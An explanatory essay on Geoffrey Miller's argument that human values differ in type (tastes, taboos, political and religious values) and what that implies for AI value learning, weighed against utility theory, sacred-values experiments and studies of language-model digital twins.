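# Geoffrey Miller on the different types of human values and what they mean for AI alignment

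## What does Miller argue, and what does he leave open?

AI alignment aims to make AI systems act in accordance with human goals, preferences and norms. In September 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller published an essay arguing that alignment researchers were working with too simple an idea of human values. He wrote that each person has many types of values, such as food preferences and religious taboos, and that these types work in different ways, so a system that handles some of them well may handle others badly.

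Miller is an associate professor at the University of New Mexico. In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Is evolutionary psychology just a bunch of "just so" stories?* (2023), he explained that evolutionary psychologists try to understand human nature by asking what challenges human ancestors faced in surviving and reproducing. He had worked on AI long before the essay. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a 1989 paper on designing neural networks with genetic algorithms, a search method that mutates and recombines candidate designs and keeps the best ones. His faculty page, the University of New Mexico's *Geoffrey Miller*, now lists AI safety first among his research interests.

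His target is expected utility theory, which economists use and which many AI researchers have taken over from them. It starts from a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. A rational agent, according to the theory, multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. In symbols, an option whose outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂, … and utilities u₁, u₂, … is worth p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

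Say a shopper gives a cherry jelly bean a utility of 3, a lemon one 2, and no jelly bean 0. A coin toss for a cherry bean or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, so the shopper should choose a guaranteed lemon bean over the coin toss. The calculation leaves out why the shopper gave cherry a 3.

Researchers can't observe a person's utilities directly, so some work on value learning, in which an AI system infers what people value from their behaviour, words or feedback. This evidence can conflict, because people's stated preferences (what they say they want) may differ from their revealed preferences (what their choices indicate they want).

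### The essay and its companions

Miller posted the essay on 16 September 2022 on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. He posted it again on 23 September on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. His user name there is geoffreymiller, and his list of posts gives the title as "The heterogeneity of human value types". (In a later essay Miller dates this one and its companions to August, which is a slip of a month.)

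Miller's essay on value types was the third of four he posted on the EA Forum in just under two weeks. In the first, *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), posted on 8 September, he argued that people's interests conflict at every level above the individual, so an AI can hardly align with "humans in general". A week later he argued that alignment researchers, many of them atheists, overlook religious values, although most people in the world hold some. Replies to that essay prompted him to post the one on value types the next day, and he thought people should read it before the one on religion. In the fourth, posted on 21 September, he argued that the body's organs and immune defences can have goals, such as steady blood sugar, that the brain knows nothing about.

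Miller's essay on value types has only two comments on LessWrong, a reader's criticism and his reply. The essay on disagreement has 33, and one he posted in October on the genetics of values has 63. An account of his views on value types therefore has to rely partly on his comments under the other essays.

### The steps of the argument

Miller begins by granting that economists, game theorists, consequentialist philosophers and AI researchers have all made good use of expected utility theory, and that one can often describe human decisions in its terms after the fact. He objects to treating the theory as a description of human psychology, but he does not challenge it as an account of how a rational agent ought to choose.

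Miller writes that within the theory there is "no fundamental difference" between a shopper's liking for one flavour of jelly bean and a Muslim's taboo against eating pork. The theory represents each as a number attached to an outcome. He makes the same complaint about three people who avoid animal products, one for health, one on ethical grounds, and one because of an allergy to animal proteins. They might all order the same lunch, but probably only the ethical vegan would object to leather shoes. Miller does not take the example that far, but it shows why knowing the reason behind a choice could help predict the next one. The claim that a utility function cannot represent such differences is open to dispute, and the reader who commented on LessWrong disputed it.

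Miller thinks some values work through reflexes or emotions, some through conscious preferences, and others through social norms and taboos. He expects values with such different mechanisms to differ in how people learn them, extend them to new cases and act on them.

To show how wide the range of human values is, Miller lists the fields that study them. He counts at least 30 subfields of psychology that deal with values, each with thousands of researchers, and adds anthropologists, economists, historians, and the staff of law schools and religious schools. Some of the 30 subfields, such as food psychology, sex research and political psychology, match one kind of value fairly closely. Others cover every kind, such as behaviour genetics, which studies how far genes account for differences in people's values. The list is therefore good evidence that a large body of research exists, but it isn't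 a catalogue of value types.

Miller expects AI researchers to ask impatiently whether he really wants engineers to master 30 subfields. He concedes that academics have career reasons to split fields and to emphasize how distinctive their own is. He also allows that a powerful enough AI might extract all the types of values unaided from a "digital value corpus", his name for an imagined record of all human writing, speech and behaviour. But he asks how anyone would check the result.

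That leaves the question of what an AI would do with the types once it had them. Perhaps it needs only the weight that a person attaches to each thing she values, and can run the usual calculation from there. Miller answers with a thought experiment. A working mother is teaching a new household AI what she likes, and she mentions seven things:

| What she likes | The type of value |
| --- | --- |
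| Chocolate croissants | Food preference |
| Cobalt blue silk dresses | Fashion preference |
| Her baby being safe | Parental safety preference |
| Promotions at work | Career ambition |
| Shibari ropes (used in Japanese rope bondage) | Sexual kink |
| Criminal justice reform | Political value |
| Going to Mass on Sundays | Religious value |

Miller argues that a good set of categories for values should help an AI learn, generalise, infer and decide better. He bases this on 60 years of cognitive psychology, which he reads as showing that people sort things into categories for the same purposes.

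He does not work through the example, but one can. If the bakery has run out of chocolate croissants, an assistant that classifies them as food can reasonably bring home an almond one. If the church is closed on Sunday, a concert at the same hour would not be a substitute, though Mass at another church might be. The mother used the same verb both times, and even an exact weight on each item would not help the assistant choose these substitutes. By this point, Miller's argument has shifted from a complaint about what utility theory can describe to a case about what helps a system learn.

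His answer to the LessWrong reader confirms the shift. Miller agreed that labeling a value a "religious taboo" would be useless to an AI unless the label affected what the AI learned or decided. He added that his larger point was that people handle different types of values very differently when they make decisions, especially around other people, and that an aligned AI would have to do the same.

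Miller wants developers to test the performance and safety of AI systems on every type of value, because learning someone's tastes in food and films doesn't prove that a system can learn her sexual, political or religious values. In a comment under the essay on the body, he challenged researchers who hope that one general method will pick up all human values. He wrote that this could work in principle if values really are "generic, computationally interchangeable", but asked how anyone could test such a method without considering the whole range of types.

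A researcher can agree with this much and still reject the complaint about utility theory. For example, she might accept a single utility function but want to know whether a system trained on film ratings has learned anything about religion.

### Six differences between types

Miller calls his general argument "pretty vague" and follows it with six specific ways in which types of values differ, differences that an AI might use.

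Miller starts with trade-offs. People treat some values, such as wedding vows, as duties that no benefit could outweigh, but they will trade others, such as a choice of Netflix film, for almost anything. Psychologists use the term "taboo trade-off" for a proposal to exchange something people hold sacred for something ordinary, such as money. People often refuse even to consider it.

How much an AI can infer about one type of value from another also varies. If it knows that someone is an Orthodox Jew, it can infer a good deal about what he eats, but not necessarily anything about the films he likes.

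Virtue signalling means displaying values that earn social approval, whether or not one acts on them in private. People do little of it about window and aisle seats, so the seats they say they prefer are a good guide to the ones they choose. Miller, who published a book of essays on virtue signalling in 2019, expects a wider gap between stated and revealed preferences in politics and religion. He adds that an AI might do well to notice some hypocrisies and not mention them.

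Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. Miller writes that behaviour geneticists have found some heritability in every value they have studied so far, and that some types of values are more heritable than others. Siblings tend to have more similar values than cousins do, partly for genetic reasons. An AI that accounted for this pattern in each type of value could better judge when to generalise from one relative's values to another's.

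People also pick up values from their culture, "vertically" from earlier generations or "horizontally" from their contemporaries. Clothing fashions and religious rituals, for instance, spread in different ways. Miller thinks how a type of value spreads gives clues to how long it will last and whether people regard it as a moral imperative or a whim.

The last difference is how values change over the lifespan. An aversion to some "disgusting" food may lock in by age ten, while a liking for particular cuisines can keep developing through middle age. Miller supposes there are many more differences than these six.

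### Where the essay stops

Miller is writing about variety within one person. He says so in a parenthesis that is easy to miss, because so much discussion of conflicting values concerns disagreement between people. His own *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, for example, imagines a domestic robot serving two parents, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease, and asks whose preferences it should follow. The working mother disagrees with nobody, but her AI still has to sort out seven kinds of liking. Some of the six differences do rest on comparisons between people, most obviously heritability, which is a population statistic. Miller uses those comparisons to tell one type from another and doesn't discuss whose values should prevail.

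It is less clear how firmly Miller holds his conclusion. He calls the prevailing view of values "dangerously simplistic", but then writes that alignment "might need a richer model of human values" than utility theory can offer, "Or it might not." He says nobody can tell without first thinking seriously about the types of values. In the last paragraph, he writes without qualification that alignment "needs to take seriously" the variety of value types. The statements are compatible, since he can insist on investigating the types without knowing what the investigation will show, and this is probably the fairest way to read him.

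He also uses "alignment" in a broad sense that not everyone in the field shares. One reader of the essay on disagreement told him that alignment means ruling out horrible results such as human extinction, not perfectly distilling human values. On that view, an AI that misjudges what the mother would accept in place of Mass is a poor product but may still be aligned.

Miller does not propose a method for handling the different types of values. The LessWrong reader suspected him of wanting programmers to study psychology and then design a representation of each value type by hand. Miller replied that he had not imagined this, and that he did not know how the builders of AI systems should account for the variety of types. He was arguing only that somebody has to solve the problem somehow. He also does not give developers a definitive list of types to test against, although he warns that without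 an explicit list they may overlook important ones.

Miller barely discusses self-deception in the essay. Apart from a passing mention of implicit preferences, he raises the idea that people hide or misjudge their own values only through virtue signalling. He went further in a comment under the essay on disagreement. He suggested that evolution may have made human values somewhat unpredictable, because an unpredictable creature is harder for its rivals to outguess, and that a learning system would then struggle to infer those values. In the same comment, he said that alignment researchers should give much more attention to self-deception about values.

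## Can a utility function capture the difference between a taste and a taboo?

Charlie Steiner, who works on value learning, criticised Miller's essay on LessWrong, though he agreed with much of it. He wrote that in any realistic approach, an AI would learn human values mixed in with its knowledge of the world, and that weighing those values against each other would be a large part of the difficulty. But he thought Miller had started badly by complaining that utility theory does not separate a taste in jelly beans from a taboo against pork. Miller might have meant that a utility function can't represent how a person with a taboo behaves, which Steiner considered a mistake. Or he might have wanted the AI to carry a label reading "religious taboo" even if it made no difference to anything the AI did, in which case Steiner thought the label would serve no purpose.

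Miller conceded the point about labels and argued instead that people decide about taboos and tastes in different ways, but he did not say whether a utility function can represent those ways of deciding. The answer depends on what the function assigns numbers to, as an example shows.

### Putting a number on a taboo

Yusuf is Muslim and does not eat pork. Two cafés near his office sell soup. Going to the nearer one saves him a short walk, which is worth 1 unit of utility to him, but its soup has a probability p of containing pork stock. The other café's soup certainly contains none.

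The simplest way to represent the taboo is to subtract a very large amount of utility for breaking it, say 1,000,000 units. The nearer café then has an expected utility of 1 − 1,000,000p, against 0 for the other, so Yusuf should go there only if p is below one in a million. Few kitchens are that reliable, since suppliers mislabel food and cooks mix up ladles, yet many observant Muslims eat in restaurants. If breaking the taboo subtracts only 1,000 units, he will accept risks of up to one in a thousand, which is more realistic. But then he should also knowingly eat a pork sausage for any sum of money worth more than 1,000 units to him. He would refuse every bribe only if no sum were worth more to him than saving a thousand short walks. The same number has to determine both the risks he accepts and the bribes he would take, and for a taboo no single number seems to fit both.

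One could instead give the taboo absolute priority. Yusuf would first pick whatever has the lowest chance of pork, and consider the walk only to break ties. No bribe would then persuade him to accept a higher chance of pork. But this violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires that some gamble between A and C, with a small enough chance of C, is better than B. Here A is the nearer café's soup without pork, B is the other café's soup, and C is pork. Yusuf would prefer B to any such gamble, however small the chance of C, so no ordinary utility function can represent his preferences.

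Absolute priorities also work badly in an uncertain world, as the philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010). If a rule forbids any risk of breaking it, it forbids almost everything, because almost every action carries some risk. If it forbids only actions that are certain to break it, it almost never applies. Setting a threshold between these extremes leads to a puzzle. Say Yusuf may accept any risk below 1%. He may eat a soup or a stew that each have a 0.9% chance of containing pork, but not both, because if the risks are independent, together they come to about 1.8%. Huemer makes the same point about criminal trials. Someone who holds that it is always wrong to knowingly punish the innocent must either convict nobody or set up a system that is certain to convict some innocent people.

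Real taboos also have exceptions. Islamic teaching allows a starving person to eat pork. Giving survival absolute priority over the taboo recreates the same problem, because Yusuf could then eat pork whenever it lowered his risk of death by one in a billion.

The remaining option is to assign utilities to whole situations. Eating pork while starving, eating it by accident and eating it for a bribe become three different outcomes, each with its own utility. Yusuf can then accept a small risk of pork stock, eat pork in a famine and refuse a million dollars to eat it without breaking any axiom. Steiner is right that a utility function can represent these choices.

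The trouble is that a utility function can fit any consistent set of choices. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One utility function explains the purchases by giving apples a higher value than oranges. Another gives a utility of 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases. Both fit what the shopper did, but the second doesn't help predict what she will buy next week.

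To predict how Yusuf will respond to a new kind of offer, an AI needs a further assumption about which situations are alike. It might assume that he will treat a bribe to eat pork like a bribe to skip his prayers, and unlike a discount on soup. Such an assumption is already a rough theory of value types, whether a programmer supplied it or the AI learned it. The remaining dispute is therefore about generalisation, and Steiner and Miller are close on that. Steiner wrote that he thought the real benefit lay in learning and generalisation, and that an AI would learn his values faster and better by understanding different values in different ways.

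### What happens when someone offers money

If types of values matter for generalisation, knowing that something is a taboo should help us predict reactions that we would get wrong if we only gave it a large weight in a utility function. Psychologists have run relevant experiments.

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, asked students from campus political groups to judge various trades. Five were routine, such as sales of food, a house or a lawyer's services. Nine were illegal in the United States, including sales of votes, body organs and the right to adopt an orphan. On a seven-point scale of moral outrage, the routine trades averaged 2.68 and the taboo ones 4.48. Libertarians were hardly bothered by the taboo trades and differed greatly from the other students, though they were only 12 of the 90 whose politics the researchers could classify. An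 AI could not simply look up a list of taboos, because a sale that is taboo for one person may be ordinary for another.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave 228 people a story about Robert, a hospital manager who must decide whether Johnny, a five-year-old boy, gets a liver transplant. In one version, the operation would cost $1 million that the hospital could otherwise spend on equipment and salaries. In another, Robert has only one liver available and must choose between Johnny and another sick child. The researchers call this a tragic trade-off because both sides are sacred.

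When Robert weighed Johnny against money and saved him, readers were more outraged if he had deliberated for a long time (an average of 3.43) than if he had decided quickly (1.51). They seem to have resented that he even considered the money. When he had to choose between two children, they were less outraged if he deliberated for a long time (3.18) than if he decided quickly (4.37). A household AI that carefully weighed its owner's taboos against other considerations before respecting them might therefore offend her, even if it always reached the right decision.

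These students and readers were judging hypothetical cases, mostly about other people's conduct. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed people with a stake in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict: 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom supported Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They described possible peace deals and measured people's anger and support for violent opposition.

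In one deal, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank. In each experiment, a random third of the settlers saw the basic deal. Another third saw it with an added material benefit, in this case $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. The rest saw a version in which the Palestinians would also give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them. The researchers then compared absolutists, who said they would never make the concession however great the benefit, with people who opposed it but didn't rule it out. Among the settlers, 46% were absolutists.

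The extra benefit softened opposition among the non-absolutists, as an economist would expect, but it made the absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. A symbolic concession from the other side worked better. Among absolutist Palestinian students, for instance, it roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust, although it did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would succeed.

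This is the best evidence for Miller's claim about trade-offs, because a bigger weight cannot explain it. Say a deal is worth −W + m to a settler, where W is how much the settler minds giving up the land and m is the value of the money. However large W is, adding money should make the deal a little less bad. An AI that had learned only the weights would predict that the payment would help a little, but it made the settlers' reactions worse. A utility function over whole situations can cover the result by treating land sold and land given up as different outcomes, but someone has to know in advance to draw that distinction. However, the deals were hypothetical, and the researchers measured anger and support for violence. Utility theory is about choices, and a furious settler might still accept a real deal.

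In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) asked 43 adults to choose one statement from each of 62 pairs. The pairs ranged from "You are a Pepsi drinker" and "You are a Coke drinker" to statements about God and about killing innocent people. Afterwards, participants could name a price between $1 and $100, in real money, for signing a document that contradicted one of their choices, or refuse to sell. A dice roll determined the payment, and a sale went through only if the roll beat the asking price, which gave participants a reason to state their true price.

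On average, participants put 59% of their answers up for sale. Most responses were either a price of $1 or a refusal to sell. This split may reflect two kinds of value, but a single scale could also produce it, since people would charge the minimum for anything they didn't care about and keep anything worth more to them than the $100 limit. Berns and colleagues reply that few people asked for prices close to $100, so a higher limit would probably not have bought many more answers.

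People's reasons separate the two groups more clearly. In a follow-up survey, participants said they had based their decisions on right and wrong for 73% of the values they had refused to sell, against 28% of those they had priced. In brain scans taken before participants knew about the auction, statements they later refused to sell produced more activity in a region associated with judgments of right and wrong. But the scans covered only 32 people, and one of the regions associated with weighing costs and benefits showed no difference. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 review, cautions that two later brain studies of sacred values recruited people with extreme views, so their results may not apply to other people.

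Other experiments suggest that many absolute values are less absolute than they sound. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, asked 50 students about 13 actions, and 58% of them said that no benefit could justify cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest. When asked to think of benefits that might justify the actions they had ruled out, the students could do so in about half the cases, but they changed their answers in only about 10%. In further experiments, people were less absolute when the harm was smaller or less likely, and were willing to trade one protected value against another. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, says that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone has reframed it as a routine or tragic one.

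Together, the experiments count against modelling a taboo as an absolute priority, and Ginges and colleagues' results count against modelling it as a large weight. In *The heterogeneity of human value types*, Miller wrote only that people "tend to treat" some values as ironclad, and the evidence supports that wording. Knowing that a value is a taboo helps an AI mainly to predict what will cause offence, and less to predict what the person will never do.

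### Preferences without reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues develop a complaint similar to Miller's in more philosophical depth. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach to alignment, in which researchers represent human values as preferences, treat rationality as satisfying those preferences as fully as possible, and try to build AI systems that do so.

Part of their case concerns options that people cannot rank. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. She may neither prefer one option nor find them equally good. If they were equal, a slightly better salary in the second country should settle the matter, and it probably wouldn't. A utility function cannot represent this, because for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Steiner's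 defence does not solve this problem, even with utilities for whole situations. One can still fit a function to her choice, but it will wrongly show that she preferred the country she picked or was indifferent.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences contain too little information, because they rank options without including the reasons for the ranking. They think an AI that lacks those reasons is unlikely to extend a person's preferences to new options in ways she would endorse. This generalizes Miller's point about the three people who avoid animal products.

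As an alternative, they suggest modelling decisions in three stages. Suppose Miller's working mother must choose between Sunday Mass and a meeting that could win her a promotion. First, separate procedures evaluate the options, one on religious grounds and another on career grounds. Second, she brings the evaluations together if she can, a step the researchers call commensuration. She might trade them off, put one ahead of the other, or find that she cannot compare them. Third, she decides using the resulting ranking, even if it has gaps. The model keeps her values distinct but still allows trade-offs between them.

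The researchers go further than Miller by rejecting expected utility theory even as the standard for a rational agent, a standard he did not challenge. But their evaluation procedures correspond to concepts such as honesty, beauty and helpfulness, which cut across his categories. A person can value honesty at work, in marriage and in politics, for example. The researchers therefore give good reasons to represent several values separately, but not to use Miller's list of types in particular.

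They also see the attraction of utility functions, which are useful because engineers usually build them to be compact. A complete list of a person's comparisons between possible futures could represent every gap, but it would be enormous and give almost no guidance in a new situation, so any replacement for utility functions would need to be compact too. The researchers mention several candidates, including rewards with multiple components and utilities that are ranges instead of single numbers. An AI developer could accept much of their criticism and still use an ordinary utility function for a narrow job such as choosing films.

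### How much does heritability help?

Miller's claim that types of values differ in heritability is easier to test numerically, but he gave no figures for it until that October, in an essay about shard theory, a theory of how people acquire values. Its main developers, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, argue that people learn most of their values through experience, starting from fairly crude innate reward circuits. Miller thought this underestimated the role of genes.

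He cited a 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies, which covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, with an average heritability of 0.49. He put heritability at about 0.40 for political values and the main personality traits, and at about 0.45 for obesity, which he took as a sign of how rewarding a person finds food. He gave no figures for religious values, moral values or tastes in food, but said researchers had found them heritable.

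That is good evidence that genes contribute to differences in many values. It does not show that some types of value are more heritable than others, since the few figures are close together and only the political one measures a type of value directly. A proper comparison would also need equally reliable questionnaires for each type, because measurement error lowers estimates of heritability. Genomic studies could not settle the question at the time, since Miller conceded in the comments that there were not yet very good ones on political, religious and moral values.

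A commenter on the essay objected that heritability is just the ratio of genetic variance to total variance, so it reveals little about how any one person's values form. If genes gave all parents an equally strong desire for their babies to be safe, there would be no variation and the ratio would be undefined. Genes can also act through experience, for example by leading people towards friends and ideas that suit them.

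Pope replied that he already expected genes to explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values, and that shard theory was about how genes do this. Miller himself had written in the essay that behaviour genetics explains variation between people, not how traits develop. So the figures do little to settle his dispute with shard theory.

The objection matters less for his essay on value types, where he wanted an AI to use heritability to guess one relative's values from another's. Heritability is a ratio of variances, which suits that purpose, but the guesses would be weak, and an AI would learn far more by asking the person directly. Siblings share on average half of the genetic variation that matters here, and cousins an eighth. With a heritability of 0.40, genes alone would produce a correlation of about 0.20 between siblings' political values and 0.05 between cousins'.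 A woman's politics would then predict only 4% of the variation in her brother's. For a type of value with a heritability of 0.60, the figure would still be only 9%.

Miller supports the other differences mostly with examples. Religion can clearly guide diet, but how far such links extend is an open question. The twin research complicates his account of cultural transmission, because growing up in the same family typically had little effect on the traits in the meta-analysis. Parents may therefore pass on fewer values by example than the idea of "vertical" transmission suggests. But as another commenter pointed out, twin studies usually compare people within one culture, so they miss whatever everyone in that culture shares. A little direct evidence suggests that some values last longer than others. When Berns and colleagues repeated their questions 6 to 14 months later, participants gave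 the same answer for 96% of the values they had refused to sell, and were less consistent about the rest.

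## Can an AI learn values that people hide or misreport?

An AI might not need to be told that people treat taboos and tastes differently, because it could infer this from what they write and do. Miller raises this objection himself. He imagines a digital value corpus that would hold every book, film, sermon and political speech, plus surveillance footage, search queries, purchases and votes. If values affect behaviour, he reasons, a record that large must contain traces of them, which a superintelligent AI could in principle reconstruct. He also gives a reason to trust the AI over his fellow psychologists, who have seen only small slices of human behaviour and whose cultures and ideologies influence how they interpret it. The AI AlphaGo similarly learned from a huge archive of human Go games and went on to beat human masters.

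It is harder to check whether an AI has understood someone's values than whether it has won a game of Go. Miller asks whether people could understand the AI's account of their values, whether they could trust the AI to use that account in its decisions, and whether the AI would need far more feedback and testing first.

Steiner replied that hand-designed representations of values would be no easier to check, and he thought Miller overestimated programmers' ability to design them at all. Miller was not proposing hand-designed representations, so psychologists are left with the smaller job of helping with the checking. For example, a psychologist who knows that people shade their answers about religion can warn developers that a good score on a religious questionnaire may mean little.

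### How people hide their values

Virtue signalling is the easiest of Miller's worries to allow for. An AI has to learn how much to discount what people say about each type of value. It should discount their statements about politics and religion more than their statements about aeroplane seats. Miller adds that it should learn which channels people use for signalling. For example, a man's posts about a cause may be worse evidence of his values than his donations to it.

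Self-deception is harder to allow for than signalling. A person who is only signalling knows what he wants and could tell an AI he trusted, but one who has deceived himself would sincerely give it the wrong answer.

Miller suggests that evolution made people unpredictable, but this is a less convincing reason why values are hard to learn. When a hare zigzags away from a fox, its next turn is hard to predict but its goal is obvious. Unpredictability would prevent an AI from learning people's values only if people varied their goals as well as their actions, and Miller gives no example in his comment of a value that works this way.

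Suppose Martin asks a household AI to manage his budget, including his gifts to his church. He says that a Christian should give 10% of his income, but his bank records show that he gives 1%. After going through his finances, he decides that 4% would be right, because 1% embarrasses him and 10% would leave too little for his children.

The AI could conclude that Martin wants to give 1% and says 10% to look good. Or he might want to give 10% but lack the self-control to do it. Or he might want to give 4%, exaggerate somewhat, and also lack some self-control. All three explanations fit everything he has said and done. The AI could ask him again, but he might answer differently if the priest were in the room.

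### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that more observation would not resolve this kind of ambiguity. They divide a person into two parts. A reward function R scores every action in every situation according to what the person values. A planner p, which includes all the person's biases and mistakes, turns those values into behaviour. This gives p(R) = π, where π is what the person would do in every situation.

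They assume that the AI already knows π perfectly, so it can predict whatever Martin will do. Even then, it has one equation with two unknowns, his planner and his reward function. For any reward function, some planner produces exactly the behaviour that the AI observed. Martin might value nothing and have a planner that makes him act this way regardless. He might be perfectly rational and value only doing precisely what he does. Or he might hate everything he does and always pick the option he likes least.

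These accounts are absurd, and the usual way to rule out absurd explanations is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could write it out. Any account of Martin must contain enough information to generate his behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Each absurd account adds only a few lines to that program, so it is nearly as simple as an account can be.

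A believable account would probably be longer, because it has to specify how strong each of Martin's biases is and when it operates. For example, irrelevant numbers can shift what people will pay for things, and they seem to shift it more for chocolate than for wine. The claim about length is a conjecture, but the researchers' other result about simplicity does not depend on it. Any believable account can be changed by reversing all of Martin's values and making his planner pursue the opposite of whatever he wants. A father who tries to protect his children is then described as wanting to harm them but always acting against his own wishes. The behaviour is identical and the program is hardly any longer, so an AI cannot use simplicity to tell a person's values from their exact opposite.

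The AI needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or how they tend to go wrong, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. It cannot get these from observation alone. Researchers often assume that people make random mistakes and choose an option more often the more they value it. An AI that assumes this will conclude that Martin wants to give 1%, since a random mistake would not recur every month. If it instead assumes that calm reflection counts for more than habit, it will conclude that he wants to give 4%. People often agree when they judge each other's motives, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

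The digital value corpus would contain many such judgements, in novels, gossip and advice columns, and an AI could learn from them how people usually interpret one another. But someone would still have to decide that the AI should trust those interpretations. Miller's types could supply some of the assumptions, such as believing what people say about seats and doubting what they say about religion. The proof shows that a value learner needs some assumptions, but it gives no reason to prefer Miller's.

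### Averages and individuals

Developers have trained language models on much of the text in Miller's imagined corpus, so the models offer a partial test of what he granted. They predict average preferences well. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of invented life stories to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and to about 2,900 Americans, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories varied in income, length of life, hardship at work and other details. The researchers ran the model before they published the human results, so it could not have memorised them. They estimate that it picked the life most people preferred in 86% to 92% of pairs. The amounts of income that its choices implied a longer life or an easier job was worth were within 50% of the human amounts.

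GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, partly for a statistical reason. If 70% of people prefer life A, a model that always picks A will match a random person 70% of the time, but two random people will agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A model can therefore be a better predictor than another person, even with no information about the individual. Abdel Haq and colleagues say that their study cannot establish whether a model can reveal a particular person's preferences.

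Researchers test that ability with digital twins, which are language models given a lot of information about one person and asked to answer new questions as that person would. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes a public dataset for building them. 2,058 Americans each spent about two and a half hours answering some 500 questions for it. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects from privacy to luxury shopping. They compared 1,784 people with their twins on 164 outcomes.

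They measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, with the gap expressed as a share of the scale. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins', which shows whether the twins' answers reflect differences between people.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
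| The question only | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins' 75% accuracy is only modestly better than the 63% that random answers reach. The full twins were no more accurate than twins given only facts such as age, income, religion and party. Their correlation was higher, but 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, up to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any version was 0.23. Stronger models have since been released. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar pattern for personality questionnaires. Many models stayed close to the population average, which kept their errors low without capturing how individuals differed.

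The twins did worse on political questions and on questions where one answer was more socially desirable than another. This fits Miller's expectation about virtue signalling, although Peng and colleagues had not predicted the result and found it in an exploratory analysis. The twins also seemed to give more socially desirable answers than the people they imitated. The study compared the twins' answers with people's survey answers, so even a perfect score would not show that a twin knew what someone privately wanted.

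The training that turns a text predictor into a polite assistant may be partly responsible. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a benchmark, Psych-201, on which this training made models from several families behave less like people. Asking an ordinary chatbot to play a particular person did not improve its predictions of that person's answers.

### Stated and enacted values

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared what people and models say they value with what they choose. They turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into multiple-choice questions in which each option expressed a different value, such as security, tradition or achievement. Ten models and 47 Americans answered these questions and a standard values questionnaire. The values expressed in their choices correlated only weakly to moderately with their questionnaire answers, at 0.41 for the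 people and 0.32 for the models. Choosing an option on a screen is very different from acting, so the study cannot show how large the gap between stated values and behavior is in people's lives.

The models' choices had a correlation of 0.99 with the human average and at least 0.99 with each other, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Part of this difference arises because each person answered about 110 questions, while most models answered all 15,000. Even so, a model that bases everyone's advice on the average person will often give an individual the wrong advice.

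The gap between a model's own stated and enacted values also depends on the question format. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that stated and enacted values agreed much better when models could give neutral answers to abstract questions about values. When models could give neutral answers in concrete scenarios, many answered "depends" or declared a tie so consistently that the correlation fell to about zero or below. A single figure for the gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the question format.

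### Do models keep types of value apart?

If text contains the distinctions between types of value, a model trained on enough of it should learn them. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested this with moral, grammatical and economic goodness. They wrote 17 sentences about good and bad deeds, made versions with more and more grammatical errors, and asked people and models to rate the morality and grammar of each. People's moral and grammar ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but those from Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, had a correlation of 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 for grammar to a grammatically flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop.

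Closed commercial models largely avoided this mistake. Some did seem to confuse morality with economic value when Cho and colleagues added a cheap or expensive object, such as a watch, to each sentence. That result is harder to interpret, because the researchers compared the ratings with shop prices and had no human ratings of economic value. A person asked to put an economic value on a sentence about donating a kidney might also consider more than the price of the nurse's watch. The grammar result gives some support to the objection Miller raised to his own argument, since several models learned to separate two kinds of value without being given a psychologist's list. It also supports his demand for tests, because other models failed to separate them.

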